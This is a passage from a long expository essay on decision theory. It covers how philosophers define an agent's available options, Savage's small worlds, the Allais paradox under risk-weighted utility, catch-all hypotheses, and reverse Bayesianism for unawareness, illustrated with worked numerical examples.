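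The experiment has other limits. The students were in Xue's own classes, the division was imaginary, nobody checked that they understood the game, and the thesis covers only the responder. Xue also acknowledges that the framework cannot weigh competing goals, such as good grades and fairness, although many students seemed to be doing that.

The model can also fit either reply. It predicts rejection if the responder considers the unfairness relevant and acceptance otherwise, and Xue inferred which applied from the students' explanations of their choices. A conventional model could explain the same rejections by giving an unfair deal a lower utility than no deal, much as Savage counted the approval of friends among the consequences of an act. An excuse that reliably led people to accept offers they had just rejected would be better evidence for Xue's account, but the one excuse in the experiment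 had almost no effect.

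## What counts as an available action outside games

Under the closed-world assumption, a planner treats every unlisted action as unavailable. Somebody still has to decide which actions to list, because in daily life nobody has written the options down. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, notes that decision theory is easy to apply at a roulette table, where the options are the bets that the rules allow.

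We can calculate an expected utility for any statement, so we can't use expected utilities to identify the available actions. For example, the statement that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but nobody can make it true now. Philosophers have proposed several ways to pick out the statements that describe options, and two cases show how the proposals differ.

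In Hedden's case, a hiker called Jane comes to a creek. She can in fact ford it, look upstream for an easier crossing, or turn back. Fording would be best because it avoids a detour, but the water is raging and mid-thigh deep, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. In the other case, from Schwarz's *What are our options? (again)*, Bob suspects that a button in front of him is a light switch. He is right but not certain.

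Suppose Jane assigns a value of 10 to getting across here, 6 to looking upstream, 3 to turning back and –5 to losing her footing, and thinks her chance of getting across is 0.6. Suppose also that Bob assigns a value of 5 to having the light on, 0 to leaving the button alone and –20 to setting off a fire alarm. He thinks the button is a light switch with probability 0.7 and a fire alarm with probability 0.3.

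| Description | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Jane fords the creek | 10 |
| Jane tries to ford the creek | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (–5) = 4 |
| Jane looks upstream | 6 |
| Jane turns back | 3 |
| Bob turns on the light by pressing the button | 5 |
| Bob presses the button | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (–20) = –2.5 |
| Bob leaves the button alone | 0 |

"Fords the creek" and "turns on the light" have the highest expected utility only because their descriptions include success. An action's expected utility depends on what might happen if the agent performs it, and anyone who has forded a creek has got across. In Pollock's *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002), a man would rather go to the cinema than read, but he needs a bus to get there and thinks there is a 50% chance of a strike. The possible strike doesn't affect the expected value of going to the cinema, because that value is calculated as if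 he gets there.

### Whatever the agent can do

The simplest proposal is that people's options are the actions they can perform. Fording the creek is then an option for Jane, and since it ranks highest, she ought to do it. Hedden rejects this proposal. He is interested in what a person ought to do given her beliefs, and he thinks that this "ought" should guide her, give others a fair basis for criticising her, and let them predict her behaviour if she is rational. But Jane has no way to know that she should ford the creek, and nobody would call her irrational for staying out of the water or expect her to go in.

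Hedden then imagines a twin with the same beliefs and desires, who faces a similar creek but can't ford it. On the simple proposal the two women ought to do different things, although neither can tell which of them she is. We could count only what an agent believes she can do, but if both women were confident, the twin ought then to do something impossible. We could require knowledge instead of belief, but then only Jane would have the option, because her twin's confidence is mistaken. Hedden concludes that an account of options has to meet three conditions:

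- the agent is able to do whatever counts as an option;
- the agent believes that she is able to do it;
- any two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

Hedden attributes the simple proposal to Jeffrey and the philosopher David Lewis. Schwarz replies that Lewis's definition is stricter and has a different fault. Lewis required options to form a *partition* (a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true) and to be the most detailed propositions the agent can make true at will. Bob's situation has four possibilities.

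| | Button is a light switch | Button is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses it | A | B |
| Bob doesn't press it | C | D |

Since the button is a light switch, the most detailed propositions Bob can make true are A and C. They don't form a partition, because they leave out B and D, which Bob considers possible but can't make true. So on Lewis's definition he has no options. The same happens to Jane, who can't make it true that she is too weak to cross.

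We could instead take the two rows as Bob's options, but it is hard to say why the rows are the right choice, since "A or D" and "B or C" also form a partition. "A or D" means that Bob presses the button if it is a light switch and otherwise leaves it alone, and he can make this true by pressing. With the figures above, its expected utility is between 0 and 5, which is higher than that of either row because it excludes the alarm. But it is useless as advice, since Bob doesn't know what the button does. Schwarz had earlier suggested that if something uncertain follows from an option, the agent must be able to make it true and also be able to make it false. He concedes that "A or D" passes this test.

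### Whatever the agent can be certain of

Bob's lack of certainty suggests another test. Jeffrey wrote that an option is roughly something the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be, and Jordan Howard Sobel required the agent to be certain that she can make it true. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, shows that these requirements differ. Suppose you have two berries and know that one is a blueberry and the other is poisonous, but not which is which. You can be certain that you are able to eat the blueberry, because picking one of the two would do it. But no decision would make you certain that you are eating the blueberry. The better test is therefore whether the decision alone would make you certain.

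By this test, fording isn't an option for Jane, and turning on the light isn't one for Bob. Read strictly, the test excludes even pressing the button, because the muscles in Bob's finger may have just stopped working, and he would hardly bet his life that they haven't. Schwarz also borrows Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the rifle. The marksman has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different positions. To count as an option, each position would need its own description that he could become certain of by deciding, but he has no such descriptions.

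The best defence is to set remote possibilities aside. Schwarz suggests in *The Mystery of Agency* that people do this whenever they give advice. We say that a doctor ought to give a certain drug, and we take it back if someone raises the possibility that the packets have got mixed up. This fits ordinary speech, but it means that pressing the button counts as one of Bob's available actions only until someone mentions that he might be paralysed. Setting remote possibilities aside amounts to a closed-world assumption about obstacles, like McCarthy's assumption that nothing is wrong with the rowing boat.

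### Decisions, attempts and policies

Hedden proposes that people's options are the decisions they can make now. Jane can decide to ford the creek, but this decision is worth only about 4 because she might then fail. She does better to decide to look upstream. Deciding to press the button is worth about –2.5 to Bob, so he should not press it. Both answers are sensible, and neither requires Jane or Bob to be certain of being able to carry out a decision.

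Whether decisions meet Hedden's three conditions depends on which decisions a person can make. Hedden doesn't commit to an answer, but he gives the philosopher Michael Bratman's view as an example. Bratman holds that you can decide to do anything unless you believe that you would fail to do it after deciding. A puzzle by Gregory Kavka supports this. Someone offers you a large sum to decide now to drink a mild toxin in an hour, and pays whether or not you later drink it. You seem unable to win the money, because you know that you would change your mind once you had it. If Bratman is right, your beliefs determine which decisions you can make, so a mental twin can make the same decisions. Hedden argues that other attractive views of decisions lead to the same result.

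Pollock objects that a decision can have consequences that seem irrelevant to the action. If he decided to run for Congress, his wife might be angry and he might feel guilty, but by the time he ran she might be excited about it. Hedden considers it an advantage that his account includes the bad effects of deciding. That seems right in this example, since Pollock can't run without first deciding to, and so can't avoid any anger or guilt the decision causes.

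Another way to allow for failure is to treat attempts as the options. Pollock once held that people can always try, but he gave this up because of cases like this one. Someone shows you a wooden block, throws it into an incinerator where it burns up, and asks you to paint it red. You can't try, because nothing you could do would count as trying. You could try if you wrongly believed that the block had survived, so whether you can try depends on what you believe when the time comes. Decisions always come before actions, so you can never be certain that you will be able to try. In a war game, for instance, the enemy may destroy the aeroplane a player planned to attack with.

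Pollock therefore evaluates policies of the form "try to do A if you can". The value of such a policy, compared with doing nothing, is

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) – EV(do nothing, given that you can try A)]

where EV stands for expected value. He explains the subtraction with an example. You get $10 whatever you do. Action A would bring another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Action B would bring another $1 for certain. If we multiply total amounts by the chance of being able to try, A comes to 0.5 × $20 = $10 and B to $11, which wrongly favours B. If we count only what each action adds, A comes to $5 and B to $1.

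If doing nothing is worth 0, the policy of trying to ford the creek is worth 4 for Jane, as before, because she is sure that she can try. If there were a one-in-four chance that a ranger would close the bank before she took her boots off, the policy would be worth 3. For Bob, the policy of trying the button is worth –2.5.

Holguín and Lederman (2022) argue in *Trying without fail* that people can try to do things even when they are certain they will fail. For example, you can push as hard as possible against a brick wall to prove that you can't knock it over. If someone asks you to lift a rock while standing still, you may feel unable even to try, but Holguín and Lederman think this is because you haven't thought of a way to try. When told to lift it with their minds, most people stare at the rock and screw up their faces. On this view, you could perhaps try to paint the burnt block too.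 But a player whose aeroplane is gone gains nothing by trying to use it, so the player's calculations still have to include the chance of losing it.

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, keeps decisions as the usual options but requires the agent to be certain that she can make them. When the agent is unsure what she can decide, Mullen replaces the decision with a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would happen if something were the case. Jane and Bob have no doubts about their ability to decide, so the results for them are the same as Hedden's.

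### Koon's argument that nobody would have any options

Hedden's first condition was that agents are able to do whatever counts as an option, and his third was that agents with the same minds have the same options. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that these two conditions can't both be right:

1. Whatever you are thinking now, there could be someone with exactly the same mental state who is about to die in the next instant.
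2. That person can't do anything, because even making a decision takes time.
3. By the condition about ability, that person has no options.
4. By the condition about identical minds, you have the same options as that person.
5. So you have no options, and neither does anyone else at any time.

Hedden has accepted elsewhere that an ideally rational agent would need no time to decide. Koon answers that this doesn't help, because human beings do need time and would still have no options. He keeps the condition about ability and gives up the one about identical minds. He traces the problem with Jane's twin to her false belief about what she can do, which would be just as false if Jane didn't exist.

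A better reply weakens the condition about ability. Schwarz suggests that agents need to be sure only of what they can choose if they survive, and the doomed person has all the same options on that condition. Koon would object that this person then deserves blame for failing to take the best option, but we can excuse someone for dying without denying that they had a choice. Koon is still right that nobody can be sure what they are able to do just by examining their own mind.

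His own account starts from the smallest units that a person consciously controls, such as single muscles. An option specifies what each unit will do over a short interval. Fording the creek is much too coarse to be an option, so Jane chooses how to move her legs, and Bob chooses how to move his finger. The number of options is enormous. Even ten muscles with three settings each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 options.

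### Options without descriptions

Schwarz concludes that no ordinary proposition can serve as an option. The description of an option has to be vague enough to leave out everything the agent is unsure of, but precise enough to distinguish it from every other option. Decisions have the same problem. The marksman presumably decides to hit the target, but this doesn't distinguish the position he chooses from thousands of others. He can also be unsure what he has decided.

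Schwarz's solution comes from robots. Suppose a robot has a motor command that normally moves it left. The robot can represent this command with a label, X, which describes nothing. It then learns from experience that choosing X moves it left with probability 0.8 and leaves it in place with probability 0.2, and that moving left is less likely on a slippery floor. Schwarz thinks we should model people the same way. Bob has a label for what he does when he moves his finger, and he expects the light to come on with probability 0.7 if he chooses it. Jane has labels that she associates with stepping into the water.

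The labels can be certain because they carry no information about the world. The main difficulty is that something might prevent the choice itself, such as a demon that watches for a particular decision and stops it. Schwarz admits this and restricts the theory to agents with full control over their decisions. The labels are also useless to anyone but the agent, so in practice he still describes options in ordinary words. Doing so rarely changes the recommended option.

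Treating motor commands as the available actions makes the list of options complete, like the buttons on a controller, but leaves the consequence function open. Someone at a river has all the motor commands they will ever need, including those for walking to a farm and asking for a boat, but may never work out that this sequence would get them across.

### Coarse and fine lists

The same movement can be listed under a broad or narrow description, and the choice can change which option ranks best. Suppose Jane's figure of 3 for turning back is an average. She thinks that if she turned back, she would either go straight home (probability 0.8, value 2) or catch a bus to the far side of the creek (probability 0.2, value 7). The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3, so looking upstream, at 6, is better. If she lists going home and catching the bus separately, catching the bus is the best option, at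 7.

A more detailed list of actions isn't always better. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a professor whom an editor invites to write a review. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. The professor knows his habits and puts the chance that he would write the review if he accepted at 0.2.

| List | Values | Best option |
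|---|---|---|
| Accept; decline | 2; 5 | decline |
| Accept and write; accept and don't write; decline | 10; 0; 5 | accept and write |

The professor can't follow both recommendations, because one requires him to accept and the other to decline. Unlike Jane, who can rely on herself to catch the bus once she has thought of it, he can't settle today what he will do next month. Hedden would say that the professor doesn't yet have the option of writing the review. Douglas Portmore's *What Are Our Options?* likewise ties options to what the agent can secure at the time of choice.

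A description of an action can be too broad even when there is no later choice to make. In an example from Schwarz, you are rewarded for closing your eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them on purpose. If you have decided to keep them open but close them anyway, you probably do so by accident, so "close your eyes" has a high expected utility. But you can't choose to close them by accident. The list of available actions has to contain the narrower option, "close your eyes on purpose", which leads to the punishment.

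### Too many actions to compare

Chappell argues in *Option Ranges* that no list of options can be complete. Between any two similar possible actions there is a third that resembles each of them more closely than they resemble each other, so the range of options is always indefinitely large. Even a paralysed man who can barely move one finger has more options than moving it or keeping it still. He could, for example, spend a month tapping out a translation of the *Iliad* in Morse code.

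Chappell directs the argument at *act consequentialism*, the moral theory that people should always take the available action with the best consequences. No finite mind can know the result of comparing indefinitely many actions, so nobody can know which available action is best or use the theory to tell right from wrong.

The philosopher John Skorupski objected that the best option is sometimes obvious, such as leaving a building when a bomb is about to explode in it. Chappell agrees that leaving is right but denies that anyone knows it is best, since there could be booby traps at the exits or a larger bomb outside.

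A large number of options isn't enough to prove Chappell's point. Someone cutting a stick in two to make the product of the two lengths as large as possible has infinitely many places to cut, but can prove that the middle is best because a formula gives the consequence of every cut. Chappell accepts that such proofs exist in mathematics but denies that anything similar exists for everyday options. The argument therefore depends more on the lack of a known consequence function than on density.

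Koon would also dispute that the options are dense. If nobody can choose to move a hand six micrometres rather than seven, these aren't two options. Even so, the list is still too long to survey. A man whose only choice, once a second, is whether to move his finger or keep it still has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences in a minute, or about a billion billion.

The economist Herbert Simon recommended looking for a good solution with acceptable effort instead of the best one. Chappell replies that a very good option would be worth a long search, and nobody can tell in advance whether one exists. This shows that we can't prove we stopped searching at the right time, but not that stopping was unreasonable. Chappell doesn't object to someone who only wants an option that meets a fixed minimum.

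"Choose the best option" then has to mean "choose the best option on the list", so whoever writes the list has a good deal of influence over the choice. Chappell's example is the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi doctor orders a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Her other options include refusing to choose and offering to die in their place, but the doctor wants her to consider only the two options he named.

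### The options that come to mind

People rarely start with a long list of possible actions. Pollock observes that there are endless ways to turn on a light, including rewiring the room and training a dog to rub against the switch. Someone who wants the light on usually just thinks of pressing the switch. Psychologists have studied which options people think of and how good those options are.

In 2003 Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab reported an experiment with 85 young handball players. The players watched ten-second scenes from matches, each of which froze when the player with the ball had to act. They immediately named the first action that came to mind, then spent 45 seconds naming others, and finally picked the best. The final choice differed from the first idea in about 40% of cases. Professional coaches rated the first ideas higher, on average, than the final choices. Johnson and Raab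 called the strategy of going with the first idea "take the first".

The result probably depends on practice, since trained players have faced similar scenes many times. Coaches and players also learn much the same repertoire, so a strange but effective pass might occur to neither, and the coaches' ratings would miss it.

Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman argued in 2019 that the possibilities people think of by default are mostly likely and good ones. Morris, Phillips, Cushman and a fourth researcher published nine experiments on this in 2021, with 3,972 participants in the United States. In some of them, people first learned what each of a set of words was worth, and later had to think of a word that scored well by a different standard. Words that had been valuable before came to mind more readily, even though their old value no longer mattered. People then used the new standard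 to choose among the words they had thought of.

Moral norms also influence which possibilities people recognise. In 2017 Phillips and Cushman asked people whether events in short stories were possible. Some participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Those who answered quickly were more likely to call immoral or irrational events impossible. This fits a remark by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Chappell quotes. Williams described a man who says his group could of course have its business rivals killed, but should rule that out from the start. Williams thought a decent person wouldn't have the idea in the first place.

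Anyone predicting another person's choice therefore needs to know which options that person will think of as well as what they prefer. The probability that someone does a is

P(a) = Σ P(C) · P(a | C)

where the sum runs over every set of options C that contains a, P(C) is the probability that exactly those options come to mind, and P(a | C) is the probability that the person then picks a.

Suppose 100 hikers with Jane's preferences reach the creek, and a farmer nearby would row them across, which is worth 9 to each of them. A forecaster who assumes they all have the full list will predict that all 100 ask the farmer. If only 20 of them think of asking, the other 80 will look upstream. The forecaster may then wrongly conclude that most hikers dislike boats, and so fail to predict that nearly everyone will ask once a sign about the farmer goes up. A forecaster who hasn't thought of the farmer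 either will predict the 80 correctly but won't be able to explain the other 20.

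## Small worlds: when a simplified list of states can be trusted

Anyone who lists states of the world has to leave things out on purpose, because a full description would never end. This differs from the hikers' mistake, which was to leave out an action by accident because they never thought of the farmer. Savage explained the problem with the proverbs "Look before you leap," which means comparing every plan against every state of the world before acting, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it," which means dealing with problems as they turn up.

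Taken to its extreme, the advice to look before you leap would require a person to choose one policy now for the rest of their life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it. He thought that people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess this way, however narrowly they limited the states and acts. But they can pick out a problem small enough to look ahead within it, and leave other decisions for later.

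### Consequences that are still uncertain

Savage formalized this idea. The *grand world* is a set of states, each of which settles everything the person could ever care about. A *small world* is made by sorting these states into groups and treating each group as a single state. Splitting a group into smaller ones is a *refinement*.

A small world's consequences also leave things open. In Savage's example, a man called Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain enjoyments. But how much Jones enjoys the convertible depends on whether he manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm. "Having the convertible" is therefore an act in the grand world, since it leads to different results in different grand-world states. If G(s) is the group that contains the grand-world state s, a small-world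 act a gives the result

a(G(s))(s)

Here a(G(s)) might be the convertible, and the second (s) settles how owning it turns out.

Suppose Jones starts with only one state. Picturing himself on a coast road, he assigns 8 to the convertible, 6 to the sedan and 4 to keeping the money, so he chooses the convertible. Then he splits the state in two. (The figures are invented.)

| | Holiday (0.4) | No holiday (0.6) | Expected utility |
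|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Sedan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keep the money | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Now the sedan is best. Jones's tastes haven't changed, but his figure of 8 was right for only part of the original state. If he had written 5, the one-state table would have recommended the sedan too. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, call expected utility theory *partition invariant* because, in a suitable formulation, a coarse table gives the same answer as a fine one as long as each coarse utility is the weighted average of the fine utilities it covers. But to arrive at 5, Jones needs either the finer table or very reliable intuition.

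### The right average and the wrong choice

Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose a friend offers Jones a choice of two free bets, each with the convertible as the prize. Winning nothing is worth 0.

| Jones wins the convertible if | Using the average value | Using the value in each state |
|---|---|---|
| the holiday goes ahead | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 |
| the holiday falls through | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |

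If Jones gives the prize a single value, he will bet that the holiday won't happen and win a convertible when he has least use for it. He would have to value each cell of the table separately to apply the average correctly.

An observer who infers Jones's probabilities from his bets, as Savage's method requires, can go wrong as well. Savage worked out the probability that the observer would arrive at:

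Q(B) = P(B) · E(h – g | B) / E(h – g)

P(B) is the person's real probability for the event B, and E(h – g) is the average amount by which the small-world consequence h is better than the consequence g. If h is the convertible and g is nothing, the observer's probability for the holiday is 0.4 × 8 / 5 = 0.64, but Jones's own probability is 0.4.

Savage called a small world a *microcosm* if it satisfies his axioms and has the right probabilities and utilities, and a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies the axioms but its probabilities may be wrong. Problems with a small world sometimes show up as violations of the axioms. For example, if the friend adds the sedan as a prize, Jones will prefer the convertible in one state and the sedan in the other, which violates the axiom that the state shouldn't affect how a person ranks consequences. This conflict doesn't arise when the only prizes are the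 convertible and nothing. Savage also constructed an example, with infinitely many states, that satisfies every axiom and still has the wrong probabilities.

The two probabilities agree if the difference in value between the prizes doesn't depend on the event. This is normally true of a lottery, since a car is worth the same to the winner whichever number is drawn. Savage thought that people would rarely be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he couldn't find a practical test that didn't rely on knowledge of the grand world, and he called this "ground for caution". *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) goes further and argues that Savage's axioms justify maximising expected utility when a model includes every uncertainty, but not, by themselves, in a small world.

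### The Allais choices in a small and a grand world

Some decision theories don't allow Jones's repair. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89, otherwise nothing
- C: $5 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing
- D: $1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing

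Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. Expected utility theory rules out this combination. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, A's expected utility exceeds B's by 0.11 · u($1 million) – 0.10 · u($5 million), and D's exceeds C's by the same amount.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility* theory to allow for such preferences. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst result and adds each increase in utility, weighted by r(p) instead of p, where p is the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three sums, B has a value of 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, slightly less than A's value of 1.

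Thoma and Weisberg object that a million dollars, like Jones's convertible, is not a final result, because the winner may fall ill or lose the money in a crash or a lawsuit. They replace the single utility of each sum with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on its original utility and with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Gamble | Small world | Grand world |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
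| B | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.02 | –0.073 |
| D | 0.0121 | –0.079 |

In the grand version, the theory ranks B above A, so it no longer fits the preferences that motivated it. Averaging can't remove the difference, because merging results changes how risky a gamble is. In another of their examples, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, and the gamble is worth 5/9. Merging the two lower results and giving them their own risk-weighted value of 1/4 reduces the gamble's value to 4/9.

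The reversal depends on the shape of the curves. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a slightly more cautious r, A comes out ahead again, but Thoma and Weisberg consider that standard deviation implausible because it would make people almost perfectly certain that bad luck will never outweigh the benefit of the million. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, recovered the usual preferences with lopsided curves, in which a millionaire's life will probably go very well but has a small chance of going badly. She also assumed that $5 million is worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million.

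Buchak also replies that a thought experiment defines its own grand world. Someone who answers Allais's question accepts that the sums are final, just as someone who answers a question about a runaway trolley can't propose to jump in front of it. This is a fair account of what people do when they answer, and it preserves her theory's explanation of their reasoning. But the reply wouldn't help someone with a real cheque for a million dollars, who can't stipulate that nothing else will happen. Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to fully specified results, so this person would have to describe the grand world before using her theory.

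### Whether chess is a small world

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) thinks Savage's theory is valid only in small worlds. He compares economists who apply it everywhere to people who believe the earth is flat. Greek geometers could have measured triangles on the ground and found the angles added up to 180 degrees, as Euclid's axioms imply, but the angles of a large enough triangle on the earth's surface add up to more.

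His reason concerns where probabilities come from. In Binmore's reading of Savage, a person imagines each possible course of events and asks what they would believe after it. These imagined beliefs will probably conflict, so the person adjusts them until they are consistent. Only then can Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, derive all the later beliefs from a single set of starting probabilities. Someone who can't imagine every possible course of events can't finish the adjustment, so they have no good reason to follow the rule when something unforeseen happens.

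Binmore says that a game is a small world "almost by definition". That would include chess, which Savage gave as an example of a problem too large to plan by looking ahead. Binmore and Savage are partly using different tests. Huttegger (2017), in *Large Worlds*, counts a world as small if its structure is fully known, and chess meets that test because its rules are known. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, also by Binmore, a world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, which is not the case for chess players.

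Binmore also thinks Savage was calling it "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside small worlds, but Savage was talking about planning a whole life in detail. Savage's son Sam still reads him much as Binmore does. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Sam Savage says his father meant the theory only for worlds in which people can list every bridge they might come to and the chance of coming to it.

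When a chess program stops searching early, the score it gives the position stands for everything that could follow. That score is a small-world consequence, even though the program has the complete rules. In noughts and crosses, the program that rated a losing square as highly as the best one made the same kind of mistake as Jones did with his 8.

The person choosing can also consider more states than the person who set the problem. In one version of an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions. People usually prefer a prize for drawing red to the same prize for drawing black. They also tend to prefer a prize for drawing black or white, which has a known chance, to the same prize for drawing red or white, which doesn't. No single probability for black explains both choices. Binmore reports that this aversion to unknown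 chances was weak in experiments that left little room to suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw. In another study, just asking people whether they trusted the experimenter made it stronger. Some participants may have been considering a rigged draw, a state that the experimenter's list didn't include.

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, comparing a decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and sometimes another kind of argument is more convincing. He doesn't divide the world into places where the theory holds and places where it fails. In Jones's case, a raffle for the convertible would be very like a game of chance, but a bet on his own holiday isn't, because the event that decides who wins also changes what the prize is worth.

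Shafer's view fits Savage's results better than a sharp boundary does, although it provides no general test of when an analogy is good enough. Adding detail to the states until nothing is missing wouldn't provide one either. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue that when the states describe every possible source of uncertainty, the Bayesian approach can't explain how anyone forms their starting probabilities.

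### Adding "something else"

Savage's simpler remedy for an incomplete list was to complete it with a catch-all, "something else". He suggested this at a 1959 discussion, published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), after the statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Savage admitted that the catch-all's probability was usually poorly defined but thought it was usually very small.

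Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for the melting point implies that a list of temperatures covers every possibility, but californium might turn straight into gas, or soften gradually as glass does. He pointed out that a scientist can still calculate how probable each temperature is, given that there is a melting point, without considering the alternatives. Barnard, unsatisfied, asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else".

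Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a gambler thinks that a penny is fair with probability 0.90, double-headed with probability 0.09 and something else with probability 0.01. The penny then comes up tails ten times in a row. A fair penny does this once in 1,024 attempts and a double-headed one never does. If x is the probability of ten tails given "something else", the catch-all's new probability is

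0.01x / (0.01x + 0.90/1,024)

This is 0 if x is 0, and about 92% if x is 1. Savage's conditional answer is that the penny is certainly fair, provided it is one of the two kinds on the list. That is correct but of little use to a gambler about to bet on the next toss. The catch-all's vagueness did no harm while its probability was 1%, but it matters most after a result that the listed hypotheses explain badly.

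To handle such surprises, Binmore proposes giving new events a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In Ellsberg's urn, red has a known probability of one third, so white gets a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of two thirds. He then evaluates bets with an average of the two. By the same method, any state later separated from a 1% catch-all would start with a range from 0 to 1%. The range avoids the false precision of an invented figure, but it doesn't specify what each action would lead to in the new state.

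Suppose Jones adds a "something else" column to his table, with probability ε. In the listed states, the sedan beats keeping the money by m = 2. If keeping the money would be better by d in the catch-all state, the sedan is still the best of the two as long as

(1 – ε) · m > ε · d

With ε at 0.1, this holds if d is less than 18, so Jones doesn't need an exact entry if he can be sure that d is below 18. If two actions would turn out equally well in the catch-all state, its column makes no difference to the choice between them.

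But Jones can't estimate d without some idea of what the "something else" is. Savage mentions two possibilities. An illness in the family would make Jones wish he had kept the money, while high inflation would make him glad he had bought a car. Jones can give each of these its own column if he has thought of them, but otherwise he doesn't even know whether d is positive or negative.

The extra column doesn't add any rows either, so it can't make up for an action that Jones hasn't thought of.

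## Unawareness: actions and consequences nobody has thought of

A hiker at a creek who wonders whether the farmer would row her across is uncertain. She can put the chance at one in three and raise it if she sees a boat. A hiker who has never thought of the farmer is *unaware* of this action. She has no opinion about it, not even that its probability is zero, and asking for her opinion would make her aware of it. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) follows the economist Burkhard Schipper in calling unawareness a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

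Bayes' rule can use evidence to eliminate states from the list, but it can't add a state that nobody has thought of. It multiplies the probability of each listed state by how well that state predicts the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A state with probability zero stays at zero, and an unlisted state has no probability to multiply.

### Building states from actions and consequences

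The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a way to model a list that grows. They start from a set F of actions (which they call feasible acts) and a set C of consequences, and construct the states from these. A state specifies which consequence each action would have. If there are |F| actions and |C| consequences, the number of states is

|C|^|F|

Suppose the hiker is aware of two actions, fording the creek here and crossing upstream, and two consequences, getting across and not getting across. Each state assigns one consequence to each action, so she has 2² = 4 states.

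| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford here | across | across | not across | not across |
| Cross upstream | across | not across | across | not across |
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If she now thinks of asking the farmer, she has three actions and 2³ = 8 states. Each old state splits in two, because it left open whether the farmer would get her across. The drinks machine's states split in the same way when somebody thought of pulling open its front panel.

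Suppose that instead of thinking of the farmer, she realises that she could get hurt. With two actions and three consequences, she has 3² = 9 states. The four old states remain unsplit, and there are five new ones: fording would hurt her while the upstream crossing would succeed or fail, the upstream crossing would hurt her while fording would succeed or fail, or both would hurt her.

People can also discover that a familiar action has a familiar consequence. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but it didn't occur to them that one contributed to the other. This discovery leaves the list of combinations unchanged but gives a positive probability to states that the doctors had treated as impossible, which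 Bayes' rule can't do.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's main result concerns what happens to the old probabilities. They assume that the person maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and that the discovery doesn't change how the person ranks two bets that differ only in the old states. A hiker who would rather win a prize in s₁ than in s₃, for example, should still prefer that after she learns that she could get hurt. It follows that the ratio between the probabilities of any two old states stays the same:

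π₁(s) / π₁(t) = π₀(s) / π₀(t)

Here π₀ gives the probabilities before the discovery and π₁ those after it. When the discovery is a new action, each old state splits into several states, and the rule applies to their total probability. Karni and Vierø call this *reverse Bayesianism* because Bayesian updating undoes it. If the hiker later rules out all the new states, Bayes' rule restores her original probabilities.

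When she thinks of the farmer, each of the four old states splits into two, so the probabilities of the pairs must still add up to 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. But the rule doesn't determine how she should divide each pair's probability between "the farmer gets me across" and "he doesn't", so it doesn't help her decide whether to ask him.

When she realises that she could get hurt, some probability ε moves from the four old states to the five new ones. If ε is 0.2, the old states fall to 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.16, keeping their ratios. The rule doesn't determine ε or how to divide it among the new states, and these values can change which crossing is better. Suppose getting across is worth 1, not getting across 0, and getting hurt –5.

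| Where the new 0.2 goes | Ford here | Cross upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fording hurts her, upstream succeeds | 0.48 – 1 = –0.52 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Fording succeeds, upstream hurts her | 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.4 – 1 = –0.6 |

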